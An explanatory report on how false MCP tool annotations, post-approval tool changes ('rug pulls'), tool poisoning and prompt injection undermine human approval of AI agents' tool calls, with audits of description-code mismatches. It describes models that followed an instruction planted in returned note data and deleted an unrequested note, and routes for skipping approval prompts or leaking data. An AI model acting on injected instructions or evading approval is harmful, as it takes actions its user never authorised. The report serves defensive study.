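# False tool labels and tool changes after approval: how they undermine human oversight of AI agents

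## How a person comes to approve an AI agent's tool call

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as reading files, sending messages or changing records in a database. The model only produces text. To act, it needs tools, which are functions in ordinary software that it can request by name. Most agents get some of their tools from outside suppliers, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of entries in MCP's official registry in the tens of thousands.

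Some of these tools delete things or spend money, so many applications ask a person to approve a call before it runs. This approval step is the last chance to stop a mistaken action before it does damage. But the person, and the software that decides whether to ask, rely largely on the supplier's description of the tool. That description can be false from the start, or it can become false after approval because the tool has changed.

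In this report, the host is the application the user works in, such as a chat program or a code editor. It runs the model and forwards the model's tool calls. A tool server, or server, is the program that provides the tools. It may run on the user's computer or on a remote machine.

### The path of one call

Suppose a server keeps a user's notes and offers two tools. `list_notes` returns the titles of all notes, and `delete_note` removes the note with a given title. (Yao and colleagues ran agents against a small test server of this kind.) The user asks the agent to delete a note called "old draft".

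Before the model can act on that request, the host has to find out which tools exist. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that governs this exchange, the server answers the host's query with a list of tool definitions. Each definition contains a name, a plain-language description and an input schema, which formally defines the arguments the tool accepts (for `delete_note`, a title). It may also contain labels describing the tool's behaviour, which the specification calls annotations and this report calls hints. The definition does not include the tool's code.

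The host passes the tool definitions to the model together with the user's request. The model chooses `delete_note` and writes a call consisting of the tool's name and the argument "old draft". The note still exists, because the call goes first to the host. The host can forward it at once or hold it for an approval step, in which a person allows or refuses it. The specification says that a human "SHOULD" always be able to deny a call and that the host should show the user the inputs before sending them. In standards language, "SHOULD" marks a recommendation (requirements use "MUST"), and many popular hosts have no approval step unless someone configures one.

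If the call goes through, the server runs its code and sends a result to the host, which passes it to the model. Neither the user nor the model sees the code. A remote server runs it on someone else's machine. A local server's files are on the user's own disk, where the user could read them, but the exchange doesn't display them. The server's code also writes the result, so a message saying that "old draft" was deleted would look the same even if the code had deleted three other notes as well.

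Servers can reach the user themselves only through elicitation, in which the server sends a question and the host displays it. `delete_note` could use this to request confirmation before deleting a note. Elicitation works only if the host supports it, and as Yao and colleagues point out, the server cannot detect whether the host has already shown the user a confirmation prompt.

### The four hints

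If a host required approval for every call, treating `list_notes` the same as `delete_note`, users would soon tire of the requests. Hints exist largely to let the host distinguish between such tools. The protocol's March 2025 revision introduced these hints. Four of them describe a tool's behaviour, and each is either true or false.

| Hint | Meaning when true | Assumed if absent | `list_notes` | `delete_note` |
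|---|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false | true | false |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes, beyond adding things | true | does not apply | true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the call with the same arguments has no further effect | false | does not apply | true |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with outside entities, as a web search does | true | false | false |

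The last two columns show both tools with correct labels. The destructive and idempotent hints are meaningful only for a tool that is not read-only, so they do not apply to `list_notes`. The labels for `delete_note` follow the same pattern as an example in *Annotations & input examples*, a page in the documentation for the web framework Nuxt, where deleting the same user account a second time has no further effect.

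Even an honest author has to think about how to set these labels. `delete_note` is idempotent only if titles are unique; if two notes are called "old draft", a second call might delete the second one. The open-world label depends on where the notes are kept. A private notebook is a closed domain, but one that strangers can write to probably isn't, and the Model Context Protocol project concedes in a blog post that "external" can mean different things in different deployments.

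The definition of "read-only" also varies. In the protocol's official software kit for Python, Model Context Protocol's *v2026_07_28* defines a read-only tool as one that does not modify its environment. In the C# kit, Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* has a stricter definition, under which the tool does not create, update or delete data "in any system". Suppose `list_notes` left the notes unchanged but stored a copy of every title with an advertising firm. The tool's author could perhaps defend the read-only label under the Python wording, but it is plainly false under the C# wording because the tool creates data in another system.

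By default, a tool with no hints is assumed to make changes, possibly destructive ones, to be unsafe to repeat, and to reach the outside world. If an author forgets the labels, a host that follows these defaults will show unnecessary approval prompts, though not all hosts follow them. It is more dangerous for a definition to label a tool read-only or non-destructive when it isn't. For that reason, the specification requires hosts to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Since the original proposal, people have disputed whether hints are worth having under that rule.

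### The forms approval takes

In current products, "approving a tool" can mean at least four acts, which differ in what the person sees and how long the decision lasts.

A user gives the broadest approval at installation. When a user connects a service to Claude, Anthropic's assistant, the user gives Claude permission to read and possibly change data in that service, within the limits of the user's own account. At that moment, the user has only the connector's description and list of capabilities to judge by. Products differ in how much this first approval covers. Microsoft's *Use tools with agents*, a guide to the code editor VS Code, tells users that installing a tool does not automatically approve its actions. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, however, most hosts treat installation as the sign that a server is trustworthy and make no finer distinctions afterwards.

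Approval for each call is narrower. The host shows the tool's name and the arguments, here `delete_note` and "old draft", and the user allows or refuses that one call. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode* describes a setting in which ChatGPT by default asks before every write action and lets the user expand the full input. Most people have this kind of approval in mind when they talk about a human in the loop. The user can see whether the title is wrong, but not what the code will do with it.

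Then there is "always allow", a standing approval that the user gives once and the host applies to later calls. Its reach varies a good deal:

- ChatGPT's developer mode can remember a choice for one tool until the end of the conversation, and it asks again in a new one.
- VS Code lets users waive confirmation for single tools or, with one checkbox, for everything a server offers. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* also describes an "Allow all" level that runs every tool call without confirmation.
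- In the code editor Zed, "always" for an MCP tool covers the whole tool. Users can limit a standing approval to certain inputs for some of the editor's own tools, but not for tools from MCP servers.
- Claude Code, the coding agent from Anthropic, accepts a rule that allows every tool from a named server, or every one whose name starts with a given prefix.

A rule like Claude Code's also covers tools that the server adds later, if their names match it. Anthropic's developer platform likewise ties the approval setting for an individual MCP tool to the name that the server reports for it.

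Finally, a call can go through automatically because of the tool's label. ChatGPT's developer mode respects `readOnlyHint` and treats any tool without it as a write action, so the hint determines whether the default confirmation applies. In VS Code, the hint's effect depends on which of two agent systems runs the session. According to Microsoft's *Integrate MCP servers with Copilot*, the hint affects confirmation in the older system, which Microsoft is retiring, but server authors should not assume that it bypasses approval in the newer one. When a host skips the prompt because of the label, no person reviews the call, and whoever wrote the label has in effect approved it.

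### Two ways the approval can fail

Suppose the notes server's author labels `delete_note` read-only from the start. This might be deliberate, or the author might have copied the labels from `list_notes` and forgotten to edit them. Either way, the result is a misdeclared effect, a difference between the effect on the world declared in the tool's definition and what its code does. A host that trusts the label allows the deletion without telling the user.

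The harm from a false label depends on how calls are approved. A host that prompts on every call would still display the name `delete_note`, so the user could see that the tool deletes a note. If the author had named the tool `tidy_notes` and described it as a way to sort titles, the prompt would give the user no useful information. A false hint is therefore enough to defeat automatic approval, while a definition that is false throughout can also defeat per-call approval.

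Now suppose the labels are accurate when the user approves the tool. On Monday the user tries `list_notes`, sees a list of titles and chooses "always allow", which is reasonable because the code only reads notes. By Friday the server's operator has replaced the code, and `list_notes` now deletes notes. The host finds the saved approval and forwards the call. This is a post-approval change, meaning any change to a tool's definition, code or destination after a person approved it. People in the field call a malicious one a "rug pull".

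This pattern has an older name in computer security, "time of check to time of use". A program checks that something is safe, but somebody swaps it before the program acts on it. In the textbook case, a program correctly verifies that a user may write to the file at a certain path, but an attacker points the path to a different file before the program opens it. With the notes server, the check is Monday's approval, the use is Friday's call, and only the name `list_notes` connects them. A call contains the tool's name, its arguments, and some details about the protocol and the host, but nothing that identifies the version of the definition that the user approved, let alone the version of the code.

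The Model Context Protocol specification allows a server's list of tools to change. A server that supports notifications should tell subscribed hosts when the list changes, and they can then fetch it again. But the notification only indicates that something changed, and the rules for tools don't require the host to consult the user again. If the operator changes a tool's code but not its definition, the list stays the same and the server has no change to report.

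Asking the user to approve every call narrows this gap but doesn't close it. On Friday the prompt shows `list_notes` again, with no arguments to inspect, and the user allows it because it was harmless on Monday. Approvals that expire sooner also help only partly. ChatGPT's remembered choice would have expired when Monday's conversation ended, but because the tool had an accurate read-only label, a host that relies on labels still would not ask on Friday.

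The two failures need different remedies. A host that recorded Monday's definition and rejected any other would catch some later changes. The same precaution would preserve the false label on `delete_note`.

### Tool poisoning and prompt injection

Both failures are easy to confuse with attacks on the model. In tool poisoning, somebody hides instructions in a tool's description to steer the model that reads it. The description of `list_notes` might accurately explain the tool, then add text that pushes the model towards an unrelated action with another tool. `list_notes` itself may still match its label. Tool poisoning would not work on a model that followed instructions only from its user. With that same model, the mislabelled `delete_note` would still delete without a prompt, and Friday's `list_notes` would still delete notes, because in those cases the false information affects the approval,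 and the model may have done nothing wrong. The categories can overlap, since an operator who rewrites a description on Friday can also poison it.

Prompt injection is the broader category of attack, in which an attacker plants instructions in any content the model is likely to read, such as a web page or an email. It can work even when the tool is accurately labelled and never changes. In one experiment by Yao and colleagues, the user asked an agent to list the notes and delete one of them, and the returned list contained a planted instruction to delete another note as well. Four of the five inexpensive models they tried carried out the extra deletion in 479 of 960 runs; the fifth never did. The `delete_note` tool was correctly labelled and unaltered, but the models called it on the wrong note. A model might make the same mistake without an attacker, by misreading the task. OpenAI's *App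 Security Whitepaper* likewise lists prompt injection, model errors during write actions and malicious servers as separate risks.

An approval step is a fair defence against injected tool calls. The host shows the user a call to `delete_note` with a note title the user never mentioned, and an attentive user refuses. But if the host uses tool labels to decide when to ask for approval, that prompt appears only because `delete_note` is labelled truthfully. If the tool were falsely labelled read-only, the host would run the injected deletion without asking the user.

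## The read-only and destructive hints in the Model Context Protocol

Basil Hosmer of Anthropic wrote the proposal that added the hints to the protocol, according to *MCP Tool Annotations* (Dumbris, 2026). The change log for the March 2025 revision lists the hints as the fourth major change, after a new authorization framework, a new way to send messages over the web and support for batched requests (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

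While the proposal was under review, Justin Spahr-Summers, a co-creator of the protocol, thought the hints would be very useful if hosts could trust them, but wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". ("Client" is the specification's word for the part of a host that talks to a server.) *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026), a post on the protocol's blog, quotes the exchange. Hosmer went further and argued that clients should ignore every hint from an untrusted server, including `title`, a fifth optional field that only gives the tool a display name.

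Under the Model Context Protocol's schema, which defines the format of each message, hosts should display a tool's `title` in preference to its name. A misleading title could hide an honest name like `delete_note` from the person reading the prompt, so Hosmer had reason to distrust display names. The blog post, however, treats `title` as harmless on the grounds that the worst outcome is a bad name on the screen.

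As a compromise, the specification calls all of these fields hints, requires clients to treat them as untrusted by default, and lets each client decide how much to rely on them based on information about the server. That got the feature into the protocol, but it left the developers of each host to answer Spahr-Summers's question.

The wording has hardly changed since. In the revision of 28 July 2026, the tools page on Model Context Protocol's official site still exempts only "trusted servers" from that rule. Under the schema's blunter wording, clients "should never make tool use decisions" based on hints from untrusted servers. The protocol's documentation for C# developers had the same sentence in April 2025. The July revision rebuilt much of the rest of the protocol, dropping sessions and the opening handshake, but the hints don't appear in its list of changes or in the list gathered since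 then.

The tools page does not define "trusted". The rule also fits awkwardly with the advice on approval, because clients "MUST" distrust hints from servers that are not trusted but only "SHOULD" show the approval prompt that a false hint would suppress.

### Why a reassuring label needs trust

Suppose a stranger wrote the notes server and labeled `delete_note` destructive, so the host shows a warning before each call. If the label is false, the user reads unnecessary warnings. The stranger gains little by lying, so the host can act on the label without knowing who wrote it.

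A host can use a read-only label mainly to skip the approval prompt, which saves the user a click if the label is true. But someone who wants a deletion to go unnoticed has a strong reason to put this label on `delete_note`, so the host can safely rely on it only if it has an independent reason to trust the tool's author.

The protocol's defaults further limit how useful the hints are. A host that follows the defaults already assumes that an unlabelled tool may be destructive, so a destructive label adds almost no information, although the host could show a stronger warning for a tool known to delete things than for an unlabelled one. The labels that change the host's behaviour are mostly those that mark a tool as read-only or non-destructive, and these are the labels it needs to be able to trust. Cautious labels are more useful in a host that ignores the defaults and lets unlabelled tools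 through.

The same reasoning applies to the idempotent and open-world hints. An idempotent label marks a tool as safe to call again after a failure. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes an agent that pays an invoice, never receives the confirmation and pays it again. A host that trusted a false idempotent label could make the same mistake. For the open-world hint, "true" is the cautious value because it gives the host a reason to check the tool's output for untrusted content, and "false" is the reassuring one.

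A host can believe anyone's warning that a tool is destructive, but a dishonest author may leave the warning out. That omission works as well as a lie unless the host assumes that any tool without a warning is destructive.

How much a read-only label is worth depends on how often such labels are false. Take an invented month in which an agent makes 1,000 tool calls, 800 of them to tools with a read-only label. A host that asks about every call shows 1,000 prompts, and a host that skips the prompt for read-only tools shows 200. The price of that saving is the number of the 800 calls that in fact write something:

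| Share of the 800 calls that write | Needless prompts avoided | Writes that run unasked |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 800 | 0 |
| 1% | 792 | 8 |
| 5% | 760 | 40 |
| 10% | 720 | 80 |

If a fraction f of the calls labelled read-only actually write data, skipping prompts for all calls with that label spares the user (1 − f)/f needless prompts for each write that runs without approval, however many calls the agent makes. That is 99 prompts per write when f is 1%, but only nine when it is 10%. Missing read-only labels do less harm because they only add needless prompts. If 10% of the 200 remaining calls only read data, the user answers 20 needless prompts but is still asked about every one of those 200 calls before it runs.

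Whether a ratio of 99 to 1 justifies skipping the prompts depends on how long an unwanted write takes to repair. Suppose a prompt takes five seconds, every unasked write is unwanted and takes an hour to repair, and the user would have caught half of them at a prompt. A prompt then saves f × ½ × 3,600 seconds on average, which exceeds the five seconds it takes once f passes about 0.3%, or one call in 360. Under these assumptions, skipping the prompts loses time even in the 1% row. If a write takes only a minute to repair, the threshold rises to one call in six, and skipping the prompts looks sensible in every row of the table.

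The case for hints is stronger when users are tired of answering prompts. A user who answers 1,000 prompts a month probably stops reading them. If that user catches one unwanted write in twenty instead of one in two, the threshold in the one-hour example rises tenfold, to nearly 3%. A host that skips some prompts based on tool labels might therefore protect users better than one that prompts for every call, provided that users pay more attention to the remaining prompts.

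However, I would not put much weight on any single value of f, because false labels aren't spread evenly across servers. A malicious author may mislabel the one tool that matters, and for the people who use that tool f is 100%, however low the average is across all published tools. Whether a host can rely on a label therefore still depends on whether that particular server can be trusted.

### What "trusted server" means in practice

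Most hosts treat a server as trusted once someone has installed it. Because a host receives hints only from servers that someone has connected to it, the requirement to distrust hints from untrusted servers excludes almost no hints in practice.

Installing a server is also weak evidence that its labels are accurate. People install a notes server because they want to keep notes. They may have checked that the developer is well known, but few will have checked the labels on each tool. Trusting a label also requires trusting that its author was careful as well as honest, because an honest author can forget to edit copied labels.

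To be more selective, a host would need a way to recognise the servers it trusts. The name a server reports for itself is not enough, because two servers can report the same name. The Model Context Protocol specification advises against relying on that name to tell servers apart.

The Model Context Protocol blog post proposes trusting labels according to which server they come from. A company that runs its own servers behind a login knows who wrote the labels and can correct them, so it can reasonably base policy on them. Labels from a random server on the internet are "informational at best". The post describes this approach as more of a design opportunity than something many products offer.

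Hints are most believable where one organisation controls both the server and the host, but such an organisation has the least need of a public standard. It could keep its own list of tools that require approval, or put the information in `_meta`, a field that MCP reserves for private additions. The post recommends `_meta` for labels that only matter in such a setting. The standard hints still help a company that connects its own servers to a host it bought from someone else, because off-the-shelf hosts won't read a private field they weren't built to use.

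### The maintainers' case for keeping hints

Hungerford and colleagues argue for keeping the hints because they can be useful without being reliable enough to serve as a guarantee. Hosts most often use them to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. If a user tells an agent to clean up old files and the agent chooses a tool labelled destructive, the host can show which files would be deleted before the tool runs. This use works even when the host can't trust the label, because a destructive label only makes the host more cautious.

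They also think labels in the interface could help people understand tools without running them. In March 2026, no MCP host let users filter tools by their hints or showed the hints as context in an approval prompt. The nearest thing was a read-only mode in GitHub's own server, which offers only the tools that GitHub has labelled read-only. About 17% of the server's users turn it on. These users rely on GitHub's labels, but they already trust GitHub with their code, so they need little extra trust.

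The third argument concerns policy engines, programs that apply an organisation's rules to each tool call. A rule might, for example, block open-world tools in any session that has already read private data. The maintainers argue that hints needn't be perfectly trustworthy if the engine checks them against other signals. I think this is right, but the protection then comes largely from those other signals. If the engine has none, a false label gets past it just as it would get past a host.

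Developers who build autonomous agents tend to regard confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxing, which limits what a program can reach, while companies want more labels than the protocol has. Dumbris, whose post also promotes a filtering product for MCP, says that authors omit hints because most hosts ignore them, and that host developers neglect hints because few authors include them.

The maintainers acknowledge that even accurate labels don't fully protect against data theft. They cite the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta": an agent becomes open to data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. The three can come from different tools. In the notes example, `list_notes` only reads notes and a web search tool only looks things up, so both could truthfully be labeled read-only. But a search query can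 contain the text of a private note, and a host that skips the approval prompt for read-only tools would run both calls without asking the user.

### Hints and contracts

In the Model Context Protocol post, the maintainers draw a useful distinction: "Hints inform decisions; contracts enforce them". If a proposed label is valuable only when it is true, its proposer is asking for a contract, and the maintainers would put that rule in the authorization layer, the transport or the environment where the code runs.

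For the notes server, a contract could be a login token that permits only reading notes. If the author's code tried to delete a note with that token, the service holding the notes would reject the request. For a server on the user's own machine, a sandbox without write access to the notes folder would have much the same effect. In either case, the host doesn't need to rely on the read-only label, because something outside the author's control enforces the restriction.

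In the maintainers' own example, a host uses `readOnlyHint` to decide to skip the confirmation dialog, and they accept that this makes sense only if the host believes the hint. The hint's value in its main use therefore depends on its being true, and by the maintainers' test that use calls for a contract. They would presumably answer that the test is about guarantees, and that a trusted author's label is good enough for convenience. That seems reasonable for a tool that reads the titles of notes, but much less so for one that can move money.

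Trofimov and Novikov use "contract" in a different sense, for a reusable declaration of what a tool supports. They list eight ways the outside effects of an agent's work can go wrong, including the duplicate payment, and work out what a tool must offer to rule out each one. The hints partly address one of the eight, through the idempotent label, but that label supplies no key by which the server could recognise a repeated request. The host can't tell from the destructive label whether the user can undo the damage or, when the label is set to "false", whether a booking is refundable.

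Richer declarations would help honest tool authors and their users, but they would not show whether a declaration is true. Trofimov and Novikov exclude that problem from their model, giving the example of a tool whose author declares it reversible when it isn't.

### Proposals for new hints

Several groups still want to extend the vocabulary. According to the March 2026 post, five proposals were open. Developers at GitHub and OpenAI jointly wrote the one on trust and sensitivity after finding gaps while running MCP in their own products. According to Dumbris, it would label a tool's results as well as its definition, and a session's sensitivity level could rise as the agent read more data but never fall.

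Dumbris also describes three smaller ideas from a discussion that month. `sensitiveHint` would mark tools that handle data such as passwords or financial records. `egressHint` would mark tools that can send data out; the open-world hint currently covers both this and reading untrusted content. `reversibleHint` would distinguish moving a note to the trash from permanently deleting it.

A host can believe the labels "sensitive" and "can send data out" from any author because they are warnings, though a dishonest author will leave them off. "Reversible" is a reassurance, so a host should believe it only from an author it trusts. If the protocol made hosts assume the worst when a warning label is missing, dishonest authors would no longer gain by omitting it, but hosts would also flag every tool whose author hadn't yet added the new labels.

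Jonathan Hefner, one of the maintainers, commented on an early draft that it wasn't clear "exactly how a client would behave differently" because of the new labels. The blog post made this the first question for any proposal. By that standard, a label belongs in the protocol only if some host would act on it.

An interest group now coordinates the work. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated 20 April 2026, names Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI as facilitators, who are also the two authors of the trust and sensitivity proposal. The group can recommend changes but not make them. Its agenda had four proposals, all of them drafts:

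- checks that run before a tool call;
- the trust and sensitivity labels;
- a broad set of labels for governance and user interfaces;
- model preferences for tools.

The charter leaves open whether labels may change from one call to the next and how they should interact with trust and human approval. The July 2026 revision included none of the new labels, so the four hints from March 2025 are still the protocol's only labels for tool behaviour.

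### What authors declare

Two studies from 2026 counted how authors use that vocabulary. Both started from the official MCP registry, and they give rather different pictures.

Trofimov and Novikov took a snapshot of the registry on 27 July 2026, found 9,234 distinct servers with a remote address, and asked each one for its list of tools without logging in. Nearly half could not be reached, but 4,838 servers listed 98,291 tools in total. For each tool, they recorded whether each of the four hints was true, false or missing.

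The commonest pattern, on 39.9% of tools, was read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world. Another 26.0% had no hints, and just 3.1% asserted a destructive operation. But one publisher, Pipeworx, supplied 45% of all the tools and filled in all four hints on every one of them. Without Pipeworx the picture changes a good deal:

| Share of tools | All 98,291 | Without Pipeworx |
|---|---|---|
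| At least one hint | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four hints | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| The commonest read-only pattern | 39.9% | 7.3% |
| No hints | 26.0% | 47.2% |
| Read-only, with a destructive hint also filled in | 52.8% | 26.0% |
| Destructive hint filled in where it applies | 12.9% | 11.7% |
| Asserts a destructive operation | 3.1% | 3.2% |

The 39.9% figure therefore mostly reflects one publisher's template. Trofimov and Novikov point out that the presence of a hint is weak evidence that anyone chose it. Many tool authors also fill in the destructive hint on read-only tools, where it has no meaning.

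The 3.1% figure barely depends on Pipeworx. Only 12.9% of tools have a destructive hint that applies, and about three quarters of those hints are set to "false". The rest of the tools are labeled read-only or have no destructive hint, so the figure does not mean that the other 97% of tools are safe.

I find the fifth row more informative about approval. It shows that at least 52.8% of these tools carry a read-only label. A host that skipped the approval prompt based on that label alone would skip it for more than half of the tools, and for at least a quarter even if Pipeworx were excluded. If one in a hundred of the read-only labels were false, about 500 tools in the full count could change something without the user being asked to approve it.

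In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) took a random sample of 400 servers that run on the user's own machine. They came from 7,258 active servers published through npm, the main distribution service for JavaScript packages. Afsar tried to start each one once, without repairs or credentials. Only 195 started properly. They offered 2,766 tools, of which 58.8% had no hints.

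Of the 194 servers that offered any tools, 72 labelled every tool and 122 labelled none. Afsar does not treat this as a universal rule, since a sample of that size is compatible with up to about 1.5% of servers labelling only some of their tools, and an earlier run found four such servers. Still, the split suggests that labelling is usually decided for a whole server, perhaps by a template or habit, and less often tool by tool. Remote servers show a similar pattern. Among those that use hints, the typical server gives about 79% of its tools the same set of hints.

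Pipeworx accounts for most of the gap between the two studies, which found no hints on 26.0% of remote tools and 58.8% of npm tools. Without Pipeworx, the remote figure rises to 47.2%, which leaves a difference of under 12 points. Some of that difference may be real, because remote services and npm packages come from different developers, but some could be chance. Servers in Afsar's sample label all of their tools or none, so for this purpose the sample is closer to 194 observations (servers) than to 2,766 (tools). The largest server offers 300 tools, nearly 11% of the total, so its choice alone could shift the result by almost 11 points.

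Both studies count a tool that nobody uses the same as one that thousands use, so neither figure describes what a typical user encounters. When Afsar applied the same method to a hand-picked set of reference and popular servers, the share of tools without hints fell to 41.5%. That may be closer to most people's experience, but it is weak evidence because only 16 servers in the set started, and Afsar reasonably warns against quoting it as a rate for the whole ecosystem.

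More importantly, both studies measured whether labels are present, but neither tested whether they match what the tools do. A false read-only label looks the same as a correct one in the list that a server returns, so somebody has to examine the code or watch the tool run to tell them apart.

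## An audit of 2,214 servers for descriptions that do not match the code

*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the descriptions of 17,030 tools with the code behind them and found a mismatch in about one in nine. The team, at Fudan University, had a language model read the code because checking that many tools by hand would take far too long. They checked names, arguments and descriptive text, but not the four hints.

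### What counts as an inconsistency

Shi and colleagues treat a tool T as a pair (D, C). D is the description, by which they mean everything the model can see of the tool: its name, input schema and text. C is the code. Φ stands for functionality, the job the tool does, and Ψ for the effects that running it has on its surroundings. The subscript "claim" marks what the description conveys, and "act" marks what the code does. A tool is inconsistent when this condition holds:

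DCI(T) := (Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act) ∨ (Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim)

Either the tool does a different job from the one described, or running it has at least one effect that the description leaves out.

The first half of the formula is stricter than the second. It requires the described functionality to match the code's, so a description that claims too much is a mismatch, as is one that claims too little. The second half requires only that the description cover every effect the code has. A description that warned of changes to settings the code never touched would still satisfy the second half, because a false warning hides nothing from the user.

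Shi and colleagues divide mismatches into seven subtypes, four for functionality and three for side effects, and illustrate them all with a tool that searches for files:

| Subtype | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared functionality | "Search local files by name" | Also searches cloud storage and adds the matches |
| Overclaimed functionality | "Search local and cloud files by name" | Searches local files only |
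| Misclaimed functionality | "Search local files by name" | Deletes the file with that name |
| Ambiguous functionality | "Process local files" | Searches local files by name |
| Resource overconsumption | "Search local files by name" | Indexes the whole disk, then searches |
| State mutation | "Search local files by name" | Opens the folder to every user of the machine, then searches |
| Data leakage | "Search local files by name" | Searches, then uploads the search term to a remote server |

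These mismatches include more than the misdeclared effects that defeat an approval. A tool that promises a cloud search but performs only a local one usually does no harm beyond a wasted call. The mismatches in the last three rows are harder for the person approving to notice, because the search returns the right files and nothing in the result suggests that anything else happened. The two groups are not sharply separated, though. A hidden cloud search counts as undeclared functionality, but it also sends the search term to an outside service.

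### How the detector works

The team's detector, DCIChecker, works from source code and never runs a tool. It first finds where the server registers the tool and extracts the tool's name, schema and description. It then collects the function that starts when the model calls the tool, along with any functions from the same project that this function calls, down to three levels. In the file-search tool that uploads the user's search term, for example, the upload may be in a helper function two steps away, so reading only the first function could miss it.

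DCIChecker also lists sensitive operations, such as network requests and file deletions, along with their arguments when it can determine them. For the file-search tool, that list might include the address that receives the upload. Shi and colleagues call the whole collection a code bundle.

Following calls three levels deep seems to be enough for most tools. In the team's call-depth analysis of 9,975 tools, about 85% had no further calls to local functions after two levels. Of the calls still open at the third level, fewer than 5% led to more of the project's own code, but 43% led to outside libraries. The detector does not follow calls into those libraries, so it can miss side effects there.

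Next, a language model compares the description with the code bundle. Shi and colleagues used a September 2025 version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A direct prompt has the model judge whether the description and the code agree, and a separate reverse prompt has it judge whether they differ. In each case, the model must give its reasons and name the subtype of any mismatch it finds.

If both answers have the same label, DCIChecker accepts it. If they conflict, even if only about the subtype, DCIChecker uses a third prompt to have the model arbitrate. This prompt includes the description, the code and the reasons for both answers, with instructions to examine the description and code before considering either set of reasons and to separate real violations from trivial ones.

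### Why one question is not enough

To test the detector, the team randomly sampled 200 tools that the detector had flagged as inconsistent and 200 that it had passed. Two of the researchers checked every tool, and a third settled their disagreements. They found 8 false alarms among the flagged tools and 5 missed mismatches among the rest, so 197 of the 400 tools were actually inconsistent.

Precision is the share of flagged tools that are in fact inconsistent. Recall is the share of inconsistent tools that the detector flags. The counts below follow from the percentages that Shi and colleagues report for the 400 tools:

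| Method | Correctly flagged | False alarms | Missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question only | 93 | 4 | 104 | 95.9% | 47.2% |
| Reverse question only | 197 | 53 | 0 | 78.8% | 100% |
| Both, with arbitration | 192 | 8 | 5 | 96.0% | 97.5% |

Language models' answers tend to follow the framing of the question. When asked whether the description and code agreed, the model flagged only blatant mismatches and missed more than half of the real ones. It found every mismatch when asked for differences, but also wrongly flagged 53 tools.

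The direct question did much better on a second test set, where it caught 92% of the mismatches that the team had a model write into 280 sound tools. Real mismatches are apparently harder to detect than invented ones, so a detector tested only on invented examples would look better than it is.

The two questions gave conflicting answers for 153 of the 400 real tools, which left the verdict on those to the arbitrating prompt. The figures imply that it was right on 144 of them.

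The recall of 97.5% is too high for the audit as a whole, because half of the test sample came from flagged tools, while only about one in nine checked tools in the full collection was flagged. The detector missed 5 mismatches among the 200 passed tools in the sample, or 2.5%. At that rate, it would have missed about 380 among all 15,123 tools it passed. At 96% precision, about 1,830 of its 1,907 detections would be correct, which puts recall across the collection nearer 83%. This estimate is uncertain because it relies on only five misses, which are consistent with a recall anywhere from roughly 68% to 94%.

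The same sampling favours DCIChecker in the comparison with other programs. It found 192 of the 197 inconsistent tools, while Agent Scan, a security scanner for AI agents and MCP servers, raised an alert on 50, and the general code scanners Bandit and Semgrep on 34 and 5 respectively. The gap still suggests that ordinary security scans are a poor substitute for comparing the description with the code. Most of these scans look for dangerous code, and an upload isn't dangerous in itself if the user knows about it.

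### What the audit found

The servers came from an earlier collection drawn from several MCP marketplaces. Shi and colleagues kept the 2,214 written in Python, the most common language for MCP servers, and extracted 19,200 tools from them. No description was given for 2,170 of the tools, which left 17,030 to check.

DCIChecker flagged 1,907 tools, which is 9.93% of all the tools and 11.20% of those it could check. The second figure is the better estimate of how often a description is wrong, because it excludes tools that have no description. Adjusting it for false alarms and likely misses would raise it to about 13%.

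Of the 2,214 servers, 775 (35%) had at least one inconsistent tool. Someone who connected three servers picked at random from the collection would have a 73% chance of getting at least one such tool, though people don't pick servers at random. The mismatches are also clustered, with 60% of all cases on the 183 servers that have three or more inconsistent tools. Another 427 servers have exactly one.

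Undeclared side effects make up 24.8% of the cases, or about 473 tools, which is 2.8% of the tools checked. This is the study's most useful number for anyone who approves tool calls, but it includes tools that merely use a lot of disk space or computing time. It also leaves out tools whose side effect was secondary to another fault, because Shi and colleagues counted each case once, under its main subtype.

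The other 75.2% are mismatches of functionality. Overclaiming is the most common subtype, at 35.4% of all cases. An overclaim can matter a great deal to an approval when the overclaimed feature is a safeguard. If overclaims never mattered, the share of checked tools with a relevant mismatch would fall from 11.2% to 7.2%, and some of the remaining mismatches would be merely vague descriptions.

*Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), an earlier and larger audit, examined whole servers. It measured how much of each server's code the README (a software project's introductory page) and manifest covered. In 1,393 of the 10,240 servers, or 13.6%, the text matched less than 80% of what the code could do.

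That figure isn't comparable to the Fudan team's 35%, because the Fudan team counted any server with at least one tool whose description doesn't match its code, while a server with twenty tools and one hidden function would pass under Li and colleagues' threshold. Li and colleagues also deliberately ignored overclaiming. When the Fudan team rebuilt Li and colleagues' method and ran it on the 197 inconsistent tools, it detected 90 of them.

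Li and colleagues' findings apply mainly to approval at installation, when a person might read the README. In one of their cases, a server's documentation described its GitHub integration as read-only, but the code contained a function for changing user information. In another, the documentation for a brokerage server did not mention that the server could submit and cancel orders. A host that prompts the user before each call might still show an accurate tool name such as `submit_order`, so an incomplete README doesn't necessarily mislead the user later. Some of the undocumented functions may also be internal ones that no agent can call.

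The most popular servers fell below the 80% line more often than the least popular ones, judging by GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity. Among servers with fewer than ten stars, 13.6% fell below the line, compared with 26 of the 105 servers with at least a thousand stars, or about a quarter. The worst mismatches, however, became rarer with popularity. Perhaps large, popular projects have so many functions that their developers don't list them all.

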